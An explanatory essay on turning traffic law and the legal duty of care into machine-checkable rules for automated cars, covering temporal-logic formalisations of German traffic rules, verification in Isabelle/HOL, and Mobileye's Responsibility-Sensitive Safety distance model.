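# Turning legal duties and traffic law into rules for self-driving cars

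## What the law asks of drivers and what a car's software can check

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all of a car's driving while it is on. It must obey the same traffic law as human drivers. Legislators wrote that law for people, who can interpret a phrase such as "due care", but a computer needs measurable quantities and testable conditions. Attempts to put traffic law into a form that a computer can process go back at least to 1991, when den Haan and Breuker proposed a prototype for the new Dutch traffic code to find its gaps and contradictions. Developers of automated cars now need a translation that the software can use while driving.

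### One sentence of traffic law

The Uniform Vehicle Code is a model law that American states copy or adapt. According to an appendix from the US Federal Railroad Administration, *Uniform Vehicle Code and Model Traffic Ordinance*, it first appeared in 1926 and has influenced the road rules of nearly all the states. After its publisher suspended operations in 2008, the National Committee on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (NCUTCD) took over the chapter on driving. NCUTCD (2021) reproduces that chapter from the last edition, published in 2000, with a few amendments.

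Section 11-310(a) forbids drivers to follow another vehicle "more closely than is reasonable and prudent", with due regard for the speed of the vehicles, the traffic and the condition of the road. Almost the same sentence is binding law in Iowa (Iowa Legislature, *Following too closely*).

To obey the following-distance rule, an ADS has to calculate the smallest lawful gap in metres and update it as the car drives. This requires a function, d_min, that takes the speeds of both vehicles, the traffic and the state of the road as inputs. The drafters listed these inputs but did not specify the function. With such a function, the software can test whether the measured gap d satisfies d ≥ d_min.

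The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) mentions two rules of thumb for following distance: a gap of at least two seconds, and the German custom of leaving half the speedometer reading in metres. At 100 km/h, the first gives about 56 metres and the second gives 50. Neither distance changes with ice or heavy traffic, so neither can be all that the American rule requires.

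### How the software plans

The motion planner is the part of the driving software that chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. It relies on perception software, which turns the sensors' readings into a picture of the lanes, signs, signals, obstacles and other road users, and on prediction software, which estimates where those road users will go. The planner then computes a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point, and the steering, braking and acceleration needed to follow it. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) says planners usually look about ten seconds ahead. A car at 100 km/h covers about 280 metres in that time, so its plan depends heavily on guesses about what other people will do.

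Modern planners work by optimisation. In simplified form, the planner looks for the trajectory τ that

minimises w₁c₁(τ) + w₂c₂(τ) + …, subject to g₁(τ) ≤ 0, g₂(τ) ≤ 0, …

Each c is a cost, a penalty for something undesirable such as a jerky ride, and its weight w sets how much it counts relative to the other penalties. Each g is a hard constraint, a condition that every plan must meet even if the trip becomes slower or less comfortable. The following distance, written as a hard constraint, becomes d_min − d(t) ≤ 0 at every moment t of the ten seconds.

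Suppose another driver cuts in and leaves a gap of 20 metres where d_min is 50. If distance is a hard constraint, no trajectory satisfies it, because the car is already in breach at the first instant. The planner then returns nothing unless its engineers have added a rule for recovering the gap. If distance is a cost, the planner does return a plan, and the car drops back at a rate that depends on the weights, which no statute specifies. But the same weights apply when nobody has cut in, and a large enough saving in time could then outweigh the penalty for a gap shorter than the legal minimum.

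Developers can also apply a rule when the software picks a manoeuvre, before it works out the trajectory. Manas and colleagues describe a planner that recognises a no-passing zone and removes overtaking from its options. This works well for plain prohibitions but does little for following distance, where the manoeuvre is lawful and the only question is how much distance to leave.

### Where driving law comes from

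D'Amato and colleagues think it is a mistake for an engineer to treat the traffic code as one consideration to balance against others. They see why an engineer might do so, because the code leaves a lot open, but they note that it is only one layer of the law and that the other layers offer a good deal of guidance.

The traffic code is the written road rules of a state or country. Courts interpret it in case law, the body of court decisions that later courts follow. Texas requires a driver to stay "as nearly as practical entirely within a single lane", and in Leming v. Texas (2016) the Court of Criminal Appeals had to consider what "practical" means. D'Amato and colleagues read the decision as allowing a driver to deviate somewhat, where prudent, to miss a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from the bike lane. A developer can write both situations into the software and, they think,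 extend them to pedestrians and other fallen objects.

Florida courts presume that the rear driver in a rear-end collision was negligent. In Tozier v. Jarvis (1985), the judges named three ways to rebut the presumption: the rear vehicle had a mechanical failure, the front vehicle stopped unexpectedly or changed lanes suddenly, or the front vehicle stopped illegally. These rules help a developer predict who will be blamed, but they don't set a following distance in metres. Courts sometimes apply the text of a traffic law strictly. Another Florida court found that stopping more than 12 inches from the kerb was enough to justify a traffic stop.

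There are few such rulings. Most violations go unnoticed, a few lead to a citation or a crash, fewer lead to a trial, and only a fraction of those trials lead to an appeal. A state appeals court's rulings are also not binding in other states.

Both layers rest on the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. A driver who breaches that duty and so causes harm is negligent. Jurors usually decide whether a driver was negligent, using standard instructions from the court. Under California's instruction, drivers must keep a lookout for pedestrians, obstacles and other vehicles and must control their speed and movement. According to a note to the instruction, taken from a 1959 case, ordinary care can include swerving as well as braking.

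North Carolina's instruction on pedestrians, the UNC School of Government's *Motorist's Duty Toward Pedestrian Crossing at Other Than Crosswalks*, is more awkward to implement in software. The judge first explains that a pedestrian who crosses away from a crosswalk must yield to vehicles, then tells the jury that the driver must still exercise due care to avoid hitting that pedestrian. So even after an ADS correctly determines that it has the right of way, it must still determine what due care requires.

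Numerical speed limits do not determine whether a driver has met the duty of care either. Under section 11-808(b) of the Uniform Vehicle Code, someone who sues a speeding driver must still prove that the driver's negligence caused the accident. A driver within the limit may also be going too fast, because drivers must go slower than the maximum when a special hazard requires it.

### Rules and standards

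Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule sets in advance what a person must do, while a standard leaves that for someone to judge in each case. The Uniform Vehicle Code contains many of both.

| Section | What the driver must do | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 11-802 | Stay within 30 mph in an urban district and 55 mph elsewhere, unless the authorities have set another limit | Rule |
| 11-604(b) | Signal for at least the last 100 feet before turning | Rule |
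| 11-305 | When passing in the oncoming lane, get back before coming within 200 feet of an approaching vehicle | Rule |
| 11-801 | Drive no faster than is "reasonable and prudent under the conditions" | Standard |
| 11-310(a) | Follow no more closely than is "reasonable and prudent" | Standard |
| 11-309(a) | Keep "as nearly as practicable" within one lane, and leave it only after making sure that the move is safe | Standard |
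| 11-504 | Exercise "due care" to avoid hitting pedestrians and people on human-powered vehicles, whatever the other provisions | Standard |

A single provision can contain both a number and a standard, so a table makes the categories look more distinct than they are. Section 11-305, for example, also requires the passing driver to return "as soon as practicable".

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed the choice between the two in economic terms. In his account, a rule's content is set before people act, while a standard's is set afterwards, when a court looks at what they did. Rules typically take more resources to create, but standards tend to take more to use, because each person has to work out what they require and an adjudicator then has to do the same for past conduct. People are more likely to act on a rule when they can find out how it applies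 to them without much time or expense.

Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate matter, since a rule may be simple or complex. A simple rule may cover too much conduct or too little. The 100-foot signalling rule is a fair example of covering too little. A car covers 100 feet in about 2.3 seconds at 30 mph and about 1.2 seconds at 55 mph, so the faster driver may lawfully give about half as much warning.

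A car maker cannot wait for a court to decide what a legal standard requires. Its engineers must choose the following distance the software keeps, or the method for computing it, before any crash, yet a court examining a crash will still apply the standard. The maker therefore has to do the work of drafting a rule and still faces the legal risk of a standard. This burden is partly offset because a fleet applies the rule at every moment of every trip, which spreads the work of careful drafting over an enormous number of uses.

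### Open texture

Legislators could not remove the difficulty by turning every standard into a rule, if the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart was right in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart's example is a rule that bars vehicles from a park. A motor car is plainly a vehicle. For bicycles, aeroplanes and roller skates there are reasons on both sides and no settled usage, so whoever applies the rule has to choose. Hart called this property of legal language open texture. Further rules of interpretation can reduce it but cannot remove it, because they too consist of general words.

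Hart thought lawmakers should not even want a rule so detailed that it left no choice. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their own aims remain partly unsettled. The people who wanted quiet in the park never weighed it against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. If they fix the meaning of "vehicle" in advance, they decide that question "in the dark".

Hart called due care in negligence the most famous example of a law that openly accepts this. Drivers must take precautions that will avert substantial harm without sacrificing too much else, and they may learn only afterwards, from a court, whether they struck the right balance. Hart observed that stopping, looking and listening sacrifices almost nothing, unless the car is taking a man to hospital who is bleeding to death.

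Hart still thought that clear rules work well for some matters, where people need one agreed procedure more than they need any particular one. His example is that it does not matter which side of the road people drive on as long as they all know which. Such rules have few exceptions, and those are easy to identify. On this view, a fair part of the traffic code should be easy to write into software, and the difficulty should come mainly from the standards.

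*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) revisits a 1958 debate in which Lon Fuller insisted, against Hart, that the language of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by itself. If Hart was right, a programmer translating law into code can take the plain cases from the text, but if Fuller was right, the program must also include the provision's purpose, even for something like a speed limit.

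### The gaps between text and test

Vagueness is only one of several obstacles to turning a legal provision into a condition that a planner can check, though it gets most of the attention. It helps to distinguish these obstacles because a method that removes one may not remove the others.

- Some words set no threshold. "Reasonable", "practicable" and "safe distance" are the usual examples, and someone has to choose a number or a procedure for each.
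- Exceptions may be missing from the text or only half stated. Section 11-301 lets a driver cross the centre of the road when an obstruction makes it necessary, and leaves open whether a double-parked van is an obstruction. Other exceptions lie outside the code altogether, among them the necessity defence, which can excuse breaking a law to avoid a greater harm. Hart remarked that a rule ending in "unless …" is still a rule. That is true for people, but a program cannot evaluate a condition that nobody has written down.
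- Provisions conflict. A driver may not go faster than is prudent, nor so slowly as to impede normal traffic. The code reconciles the two by excusing slow driving that is "necessary for safe operation", which hands the software another standard. Duties to two people can also collide, as when the only way to miss a pedestrian leads into oncoming traffic.
- The car's sensors cannot establish some of the facts. Under section 11-504 drivers must take proper precaution on seeing a child or an "obviously confused, incapacitated or intoxicated person". A programmer could formalise the duty perfectly and still have no detector for confusion. Even simple facts can go wrong: Manas and colleagues note that small disturbances to an image can make a neural network take a stop sign for a speed-limit sign.
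- The law changes at the border. Each US state has its own code and its own case law, and a right turn on red is legal in most of them but illegal in some countries.

Researchers, companies and regulators have tried six main ways to apply legal duties to self-driving cars. Some researchers translate the traffic code, provision by provision, into temporal logic, a logic for statements about what holds always, eventually or within a stated time. The company Mobileye proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical model of safe distances and proper responses, as an interpretation of the duty of care. Other researchers use deontic logic, the logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden, to reason about duties that have exceptions or that a driver has already broken. D'Amato and colleagues rank the duties, much as courts do, so that the planner follows the higher-ranked duty when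 two conflict. More recent systems use a language model to interpret the legal text and guide the planner. British law and a 2026 UN regulation state the standard in words and compare the car's driving with that of a careful and competent human driver.

These approaches differ on three questions. Can two people translate the same provision and reliably end up with the same rule? Should a car ever break the letter of the law? Is the law a good enough source of ethics for driving?

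## Writing the traffic code in temporal logic

The most direct way to turn the traffic code into software is to rewrite it, provision by provision, as formulas that a computer can check. Much of this work comes from two research groups in Munich, Matthias Althoff's and Alois Knoll's. They mostly translate the German traffic code, the Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO).

Rizaldi and Althoff (2015), in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, give a legal reason to formalise traffic rules. They treat the rules as engineering requirements and argue that nobody can hold a car responsible for a collision if it provably always meets them. This claim seems too strong, because such a proof would protect a manufacturer only to the extent that the formulas also capture the duty of care.

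In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) say they think exact rules are feasible for automated cars because the cars record the traffic around them. They attribute the vagueness of traffic rules to courts having to decide cases on poor evidence. Better recordings address that reason for vagueness but do not remove the open texture that Hart described.

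### Always, eventually and within t seconds

A formula in temporal logic is true or false of a trace, which lists what was the case at each moment of a drive. Its building blocks are simple statements such as "the car is at a standstill", joined by "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "implies" (→). The temporal operators say when a statement has to hold:

- G φ ("always"): φ holds at every moment from now until the end of the trace.
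- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds at some moment from now on.
- F[0,t] φ ("within t seconds"): φ holds at some moment in the next t seconds.
- O φ ("once"): φ held at some moment in the past.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) has "always" and "eventually" but no clock, so "the car eventually stops" is true whether stopping takes two seconds or two hours. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds the time intervals. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022), in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, use it for the stop sign. Slightly simplified, their formula is

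G( crosses_stop_line ∧ at_stop_sign ∧ ¬traffic_light → O( G[0,3]( stop_line_ahead ∧ standstill ) ) )

The rule requires that whenever the car crosses the line at a stop sign, and no working traffic light controls the junction, it must already have stood still behind the line for three seconds. The German sign tells drivers to stop and give way. The researchers chose the three-second duration and the requirement to stop within a metre of the line.

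### From provision to formula

In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) divide the job into two parts. Codification puts a legal provision into logical form but leaves terms such as "safe distance" undefined. Concretisation, which they found harder, defines those terms in metres and seconds.

In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) codify each provision by splitting it into a premise (when the rule applies) and a conclusion (what the driver must then do). They then search the code for exceptions, negate them and add them to the premise. For example, the exceptions to the ban on passing on the right are scattered over several sections of the StVO. With these added, the premise is that the car is not in a diverging lane, an acceleration lane or dense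 traffic, and is either outside a built-up area or on a motorway. The conclusion is that the car must not be behind another vehicle, then to its right, then in front of it.

To make legal terms precise, the researchers use court decisions and legal commentaries. The StVO does not define overtaking, so Esterle and colleagues rely on a 1968 ruling that merely passing a vehicle counts as overtaking. The StVO also requires an overtaking driver to be "substantially" faster, and a 2009 ruling set the minimum difference for lorries at 10 km/h. They found no figure for cars, so they used the lorry figure.

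Courts have been more specific about following distance. According to *A. Sicherheitsabstand*, from the legal publisher Haufe, the StVO gives a distance in metres only for lorries and buses. Courts have held that on a fast road the gap must be at least the distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds, and they separately treat a gap below 0.8 seconds as an endangering distance. At 100 km/h these come to about 42 and 22 metres. Esterle and colleagues could find no legal figure for "dense traffic", so they defined it as eight or more road users within 20 metres.

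Maierhofer and colleagues add a step before writing a formula, restating the provision in exact prose so that lawyers who do not read logic can compare it with the law. They then define predicates, which are true-or-false tests on measured positions, speeds and accelerations, and combine them into a formula that matches the prose. Finally, they run the formula on recorded traffic.

### An example: braking without a compelling reason

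The first sentence of § 4(1) StVO requires a sufficient following distance. The second protects the driver behind by forbidding the driver ahead to brake hard without a compelling reason. DRK Saarland, a regional Red Cross association, reprints the German text: "Wer vorausfährt, darf nicht ohne zwingenden Grund stark bremsen."

Maierhofer and colleagues combine this sentence with a standard commentary and a provision of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty behind many national codes. Their prose version treats braking as unnecessary except in three cases. If there is no vehicle ahead, the car may brake up to a threshold. If there is a vehicle ahead, the car may brake harder than that vehicle by up to a threshold. If the car is already closer than the safe distance, it may brake as hard as necessary.

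The predicates they need are whether another vehicle is in the same lane, whether it is in front, and whether the car is keeping a safe distance from it. They also need the accelerations of both vehicles, with braking as a negative number. Both thresholds are −2 m/s². Following the prose version, unnecessary braking then means

a < 0 ∧ [ (no vehicle ahead ∧ a < −2) ∨ (vehicle ahead ∧ safe distance kept ∧ a − a_ahead < −2) ]

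and the rule is G ¬unnecessary_braking: at no moment does the car brake unnecessarily.

If the car ahead brakes at 4 m/s² and the gap is safe, the automated car may brake at 5 m/s², because the difference is only 1 m/s², but not at 7 m/s². If another driver has just cut in and left too little room, the automated car may also brake at 7 m/s².

Very little of this comes from the sentence in the StVO, which gives no figure for "hard". A threshold of 2 m/s² is a mild interpretation of the word. It is a fifth of the maximum deceleration the researchers assume for the car, and a car braking at that rate from 100 km/h would take about 14 seconds to stop.

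The definition of a compelling reason matters more. The prose version mentions an "obstacle", but the predicate covers only vehicles, so a car that brakes firmly on an empty road for a deer or a fallen ladder violates the formula. In *BGE 115 IV 248* (1989), the Federal Supreme Court of Switzerland heard an appeal under a similar Swiss rule from a driver who had braked fully for animals. The lower court had found no emergency and thought it irrelevant whether foxes or mice were crossing. To cover such cases, a programmer would need a list of the animals that justify braking and a detector that could tell them apart.

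The researchers also introduced the comparison with the vehicle ahead, which can make the formula classify barely noticeable slowing as unnecessary braking. If the vehicle ahead accelerates at 2 m/s² while the automated car slows at 0.5 m/s², the difference is −2.5 m/s², and the formula counts this as a violation. The formula also has no predicate for a vehicle behind, although the German sentence is about someone "driving ahead" and so presumably implies a follower. A single moment over the threshold is enough for a violation, whereas a court might overlook a brief touch of the brakes.

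The published predicate also has "implies" after a < 0 where the prose version needs "and". Taken literally, it would flag every car that is not braking. About 95% of the recorded drivers passed the test, so the software almost certainly did not work that way. A human reader corrects such a slip without noticing it, but a planner that used the printed predicate would apply it as written.

### How often recorded drivers break the formulas

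Maierhofer and colleagues' motorway paper presents nine rules. These cover safe distance, braking, speed limits, impeding traffic, stopping, driving faster than the traffic to the left, turning and reversing, the emergency lane in a jam, and making room for joining vehicles. The researchers tested all but the last rule on more than 2,500 vehicles from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways.

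Esterle and colleagues formalised six rules for roads with separate carriageways and tested them on recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China. The intersection paper has five rules, which cover stop signs, traffic lights, priority to the right, priority signs and left turns. It uses recordings of drivers at two German junctions.

| Formalised rule | Source | Share in breach |
|---|---|---|
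| Safe distance to the vehicle ahead | Maierhofer and colleagues, motorways | 37% of vehicles |
| Speed limit | same | 22% of vehicles |
| No unnecessary braking | same | 5% of vehicles |
| Not faster than traffic to the left | same | 0.8% of vehicles |
| Not impeding traffic | same | 0.2% of vehicles |
| Any of the eight rules tested | same | 63% of vehicles |
| Safe distance to the vehicle ahead | Esterle and colleagues, merging | about 8% of the time in Germany, 4% in China |
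| Safe distance to the vehicle behind when changing lane | same | about a quarter of lane changes |
| Zipper merge (taking turns where a lane ends) | same | about 1% of vehicles in Germany, over 2% in China |
| Stop sign | Maierhofer and colleagues, intersections | about 10% of vehicles |

These figures are hard to compare. A vehicle in the motorway data counts as a violator after a single breach, however brief, while Esterle and colleagues measured following distance by the share of time in breach. The Chinese drivers were also judged by German rules.

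Some of the low figures mean little. No motorway driver broke the rules on stopping, reversing or the emergency lane, but the recordings contained no situations that those rules cover. The stop-sign figure understates how often drivers broke the rule, because it counts vehicles that never passed a stop sign as compliant. Most vehicles at the two junctions were in that group, so at least about a fifth of those that did pass a stop sign must have broken the rule. Drivers who broke it typically rolled slowly over the line, or stopped on it or just past it. The same paper reports that 18% of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, but those vehicles were simulated.

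The safe-distance results depend heavily on the assumed reaction time and braking strength. Maierhofer and colleagues assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and very strong brakes, which suits a machine better than a person. Under these assumptions, two cars both travelling at 100 km/h need a gap of only about 10 metres, a quarter of what the German courts require. More than a third of drivers still failed, and many of those who passed would presumably have failed the courts' test. Esterle and colleagues used a reaction time of one second. They found more violations than an earlier study, and attribute the difference to that study's assumption of zero reaction time.

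If many human drivers break a formula in a test, they may be breaking the law or the formula may be wrong, and we can't tell which from the recording alone. Esterle and colleagues suggest that a violation rate close to 100% would point to a mistake in the formula, and their test did help them find errors in their predicates. We expect such tests to catch gross errors, but they are much less useful for deciding whether "sufficient" should mean 10 metres or 42.

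### Proofs in Isabelle/HOL

Rizaldi and colleagues wanted more certainty than testing provides. They used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, on three sentences from the German provision on overtaking:

1. The driver must not endanger anyone behind when moving to the left lane: G( begins_overtaking → safe_distance_behind ).
2. The driver must return to the right lane as soon as possible: G( merges ↔ safe_to_return ).
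3. The driver must not obstruct the vehicle being passed: G( finishes_overtaking → safe_distance_behind ).

They defined the stages of overtaking geometrically. The manoeuvre begins when the car first touches the lane divider and ends when it is wholly back in its original lane. They then proved that their software detects the lane changes correctly, and that their safe-distance test accepts a gap if and only if the two cars would not collide when the front car brakes fully and the rear car does the same after its reaction time.

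They tested the formulas on one simulated manoeuvre from an existing planner and used no recorded driving data. The car met the first and third formulas but failed the second, because the double arrow requires it to start returning at the instant that returning becomes safe, and it started later. When the researchers replaced the double arrow with a single one, so that the car may return only when it is safe, the manoeuvre passed. But a car that stays in the left lane for the rest of the journey also satisfies the weaker formula, which therefore no longer includes the duty to return "as soon as possible". Esterle and colleagues relaxed the same provision in the same way. A formula with a time limit, such as "within five seconds of its becoming safe", would keep the duty, but it would need another number that the law does not supply.

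Isabelle can also generate the program from the definitions, so a user has to trust the generator rather than a programmer. The proofs are about exact real numbers, but the test program used the computer's rounded ones, which left a small gap between them. *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* (Rizaldi and Immler, 2026) publishes the proofs for the safe-distance rule and offers them to manufacturers as a specification.

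*Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* argues that the Munich formalisations lack the verification needed to show that they help real automated driving systems. This seems only partly fair to the Isabelle work, whose proofs verify that the program matches its definitions but cannot verify that the definitions match the law. For that, the researchers still depend on lawyers. Rizaldi and colleagues and both teams led by Maierhofer had legal advice, while Esterle and colleagues left checking their legal analysis to future work.

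### Robustness: by how much a car meets a rule

Every formula so far has been either true or false. Signal temporal logic (STL) can also produce a number, called robustness, which measures how far a drive is from the boundary between compliance and violation. Robustness is positive when the car follows the rule and negative when the car breaks it.

For the condition d ≥ d_min, the robustness at one moment is d − d_min. With a gap of 60 metres and a minimum of 50 it is +10, and with a gap of 45 it is −5. Longer formulas follow a few conventions:

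- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of the two values, and "or" the larger.
- "Always" takes the lowest value over the period, and "eventually" the highest.

The robustness of "always keep a safe distance" is the margin at the worst moment of the drive. Manas and colleagues think this is useful for provisions such as a "sufficient" distance, where an engineer learns more from the margin than from a bare pass. German courts similarly distinguish a gap that is too short from one that endangers people.

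The score does not reflect how long a violation lasts. A car that is 5 metres too close scores −5 whether it stays there for an instant or an hour. A formula that combines distance with braking also has to compare metres with metres per second squared, so someone must first decide how much weight to give each.

### Putting a formula into the planner

The arrangement least tied to the planner is a monitor, a program that tracks the car's movements and reports when a formula becomes false. Esterle and colleagues convert each formula into an automaton, which has a fixed set of states and updates its current state at every time step. A monitor works with any planner, but it cannot suggest a better plan. It can also examine a recording after a crash, which was one purpose of the Isabelle work.

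A filter applies the same test before the car moves. The planner proposes several trajectories, and the filter discards those that would break a rule if other road users move as predicted. Christian Pek and colleagues developed a related safeguard, summarised by the science news service Scimex. Their algorithm works alongside any planner and calculates safe plans to fall back on if something unexpected happens. In tests on recorded city traffic, it never proposed an unsafe route. The guarantee assumes that other road users obey physical and legal limits. This is a significant limitation if 63% of motorway drivers break at least one formalised rule within a few seconds of recording, though how much it matters depends on which limits the algorithm assumes.

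The closest integration puts the formula into the planner's optimisation. If ρ(τ) is the robustness of trajectory τ, the planner can treat ρ(τ) ≥ 0 as a hard constraint. For a rule that the car may sometimes break, it can instead add a penalty term that grows as ρ(τ) falls. In a 2025 survey of the field, Manas and colleagues report both uses of STL and describe a modular system by Shi and Wang that guides trajectory planning with digitised traffic rules.

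Temporal operators help with the cut-in that defeated a plain distance constraint in the previous section. Maierhofer and colleagues' rule for following distance is, in simplified form,

G( vehicle_ahead ∧ ¬O[0,3]( cut_in_begins ) → safe_distance )

This suspends the distance requirement for three seconds after another vehicle starts to cut in. Suppose the cut-in leaves an automated car travelling at 100 km/h with a gap of 20 metres. If the required gap in metres is half the speed in km/h, and the other car holds its speed, the automated car must brake at about 3 m/s² and slow to about 67 km/h to comply after three seconds. This braking exceeds the threshold for hard braking, and is lawful under these formulas only because the braking rule makes an exception when the gap is too short. A longer grace period would allow gentler braking but leave the car too close for longer.

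### How much of the code the formulas cover

The papers above cover only a small part of the law. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's official edition of the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013) runs to 81 pages, and the papers formalise at most a few dozen of its sentences. Manas and colleagues call encoding a whole traffic code arduous and note that researchers often start with a subset, such as motorway rules. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) adds that earlier formalisations left out the spatial side of the rules and that only one of them dealt with junctions.

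In *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification*, Alves and Schwammberger (2022) aim for a complete machine-readable code, starting with rules 170 and 171 of the UK Highway Code, on entering a road junction. They use a spatial logic to describe the layout, such as free road in front of the car followed by a gap at least as long as the car, and a flow diagram to set out the order of the driver's steps. They combine these in a timed automaton, which has clocks as well as states, so the model can include the time spent looking for a gap. They do not specify the size of the gap or the time limits, so in Rizaldi's terms they have codified the two rules without fully concretising them.

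Alves and Schwammberger plan to find conflicting rules by running many such automata together in a model checker, a program that searches all possible sequences of events. Their example of a conflict is a red light combined with a green arrow that permits a turn. They also list unsolved problems, including a broken traffic light, where a car that always follows the rules might wait forever.

The researchers have several replies to the objection. Esterle and colleagues limit themselves to one kind of road, and a manufacturer whose system works only on motorways needs only the rules for motorways. Maierhofer and colleagues built their predicates to be reused, put further formulas online and invited lawyers and developers elsewhere to contribute. Alves and Schwammberger point out that some rules, such as the ban on checking a phone while driving, need no translation because an automated car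 cannot break them. Even a partial translation can help lawmakers. Esterle and colleagues found that the StVO gives drivers in a continuing lane the right of way but also requires them to let others merge in turn, without saying which provision is the exception.

These replies seem adequate if the remaining rules are like those already translated, but we doubt that they are. Esterle and colleagues leave out pedestrians, cyclists and limited visibility. The intersection paper leaves out pedestrians, cyclists and signals from police officers, and assumes a clear view of the junction. In these situations a driver has to rely more on judgement than on a measured gap, so the remaining rules are probably harder to translate.

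The general duties at the start of the StVO are even harder to formalize. Maierhofer and colleagues use § 1(2), which forbids endangering or needlessly obstructing others, as a basis for their rules on slow driving and on joining vehicles. Researchers can turn a broad standard into specific rules this way, but only for situations they have thought of. None of these papers has a formula for § 1(1), which requires constant caution from everyone on the road.

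## Defining the duty of care by a formula

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) started from the general duty of care instead of individual provisions. They worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, and they call their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a formal interpretation of that duty. They reason that nobody could drive while allowing for the worst that every other road user might do. Careful drivers make reasonable assumptions about other people, which RSS expresses as numbers, and leave enough room for anything within those assumptions.

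They wanted a proof because they thought test driving could never provide enough evidence. They estimate that an hour of human driving carries about a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident, and they expect society to demand that machines be a thousand times safer. Showing this on the road would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and testers would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

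### Three demands and five rules

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want an interpretation of the duty of care to be sound, useful and efficiently verifiable. A sound interpretation agrees with how people understand the law. They also want to prove that there would be no accidents if everyone followed it, a result they call "utopia". A useful interpretation lets the car drive with some agility. For example, they reject an interpretation that lets a driver change lanes only into a gap so large that nobody else has to adjust, because a car that followed it would block traffic. Verification is difficult because an action that looks harmless now might lead to an accident much later, so engineers need a way to check each action without tracing all its consequences.

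The model formalises five rules that the researchers regard as common sense:

1. Don't run into the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something other drivers give you, and never take it.
4. Be careful where you can't see well.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must.

The fifth rule comes closest to the general duty, and D'Amato and colleagues describe it as a form of the legal duty of care.

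### Deriving the following distance

To obey the first rule, a driver must leave enough room to stop if the car in front suddenly brakes. The formula takes the speeds of the rear and front cars, v_r and v_f, and four parameters. These are the response time ρ, the hardest acceleration a_acc of the rear car during that time, the weakest braking b_min that the rear car may use afterwards, and the hardest braking b_max that its driver has to expect from the front car. The minimum distance is

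d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + a_acc ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 3 m/s², minimum braking of 4 m/s² and maximum braking of 8 m/s².

- During the response time, the rear car covers v_r ρ = 15 metres at its current speed.
- In the worst case it was accelerating when the front car braked, which adds ½ a_acc ρ², or 0.4 metres.
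- It is then travelling at 31.5 m/s and brakes at only 4 m/s², so it needs another 124 metres to stop.
- The front car also moves forward while braking. At 8 m/s² it stops after 56.3 metres, which come off the total.

The result is about 83 metres. Comparing where the two cars stop is enough, because the rear car brakes less hard. After their speeds match, the front car is always slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. About 68 of the 83 metres come from the difference between the two braking distances, and about 15 from the response time.

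The safe-distance test that Rizaldi and colleagues verified in Isabelle closely resembles the one in RSS, but it doesn't assume that the rear car accelerates during the response time. RSS also defines what both drivers must do once the gap is too short and who is responsible if they crash.

### Danger, proper response and blame

Cars in neighbouring lanes often drive side by side, so RSS also defines a safe sideways distance. The calculation assumes that both cars move towards each other during the response time and then stop their sideways movement. It also adds a small margin for the wobble of ordinary driving. A situation is dangerous only when the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways.

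The proper response depends on how the danger arose. If one car was following another and the gap became too short, the rear car may do anything during its response time except accelerate harder than a_acc. After that, it must brake at b_min or more until the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than b_max during this time. If the cars were side by side and one moved across, both must stop moving towards each other. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* assigns responsibility for a crash to the party that did not make the proper response.

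These definitions can handle the driver who cuts in 20 metres ahead, which a hard constraint on distance could not. The lengthwise gap is already too short while the other car is in the next lane, so the danger begins when that car moves across, and its driver must break off the manoeuvre. If the driver carries on, the automated car must still brake or swerve if it can do so without breaching its duties to anyone else. A planner can treat this duty as a hard constraint because it restricts the car's next action, and a car can brake even when it is too close.

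Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which responds properly won't hit the car in front. A crash can happen only in a dangerous situation. The gap was safe just before each dangerous situation began, and a safe gap is by definition long enough for the proper response to prevent a collision. After that response, the car is safe until the next dangerous situation, where the same argument applies. They extend the proof to sideways movement and conclude that there would be no collisions if all cars responded properly.

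The definitions also require little computation. The software can work out the proper response to each nearby car separately and then apply the strictest limit, because the responses never conflict. They could conflict if RSS also required drivers to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, since the car ahead might be braking at the same moment.

At junctions, one route has priority over the other. A driver with a green light has priority but must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is room to stop.

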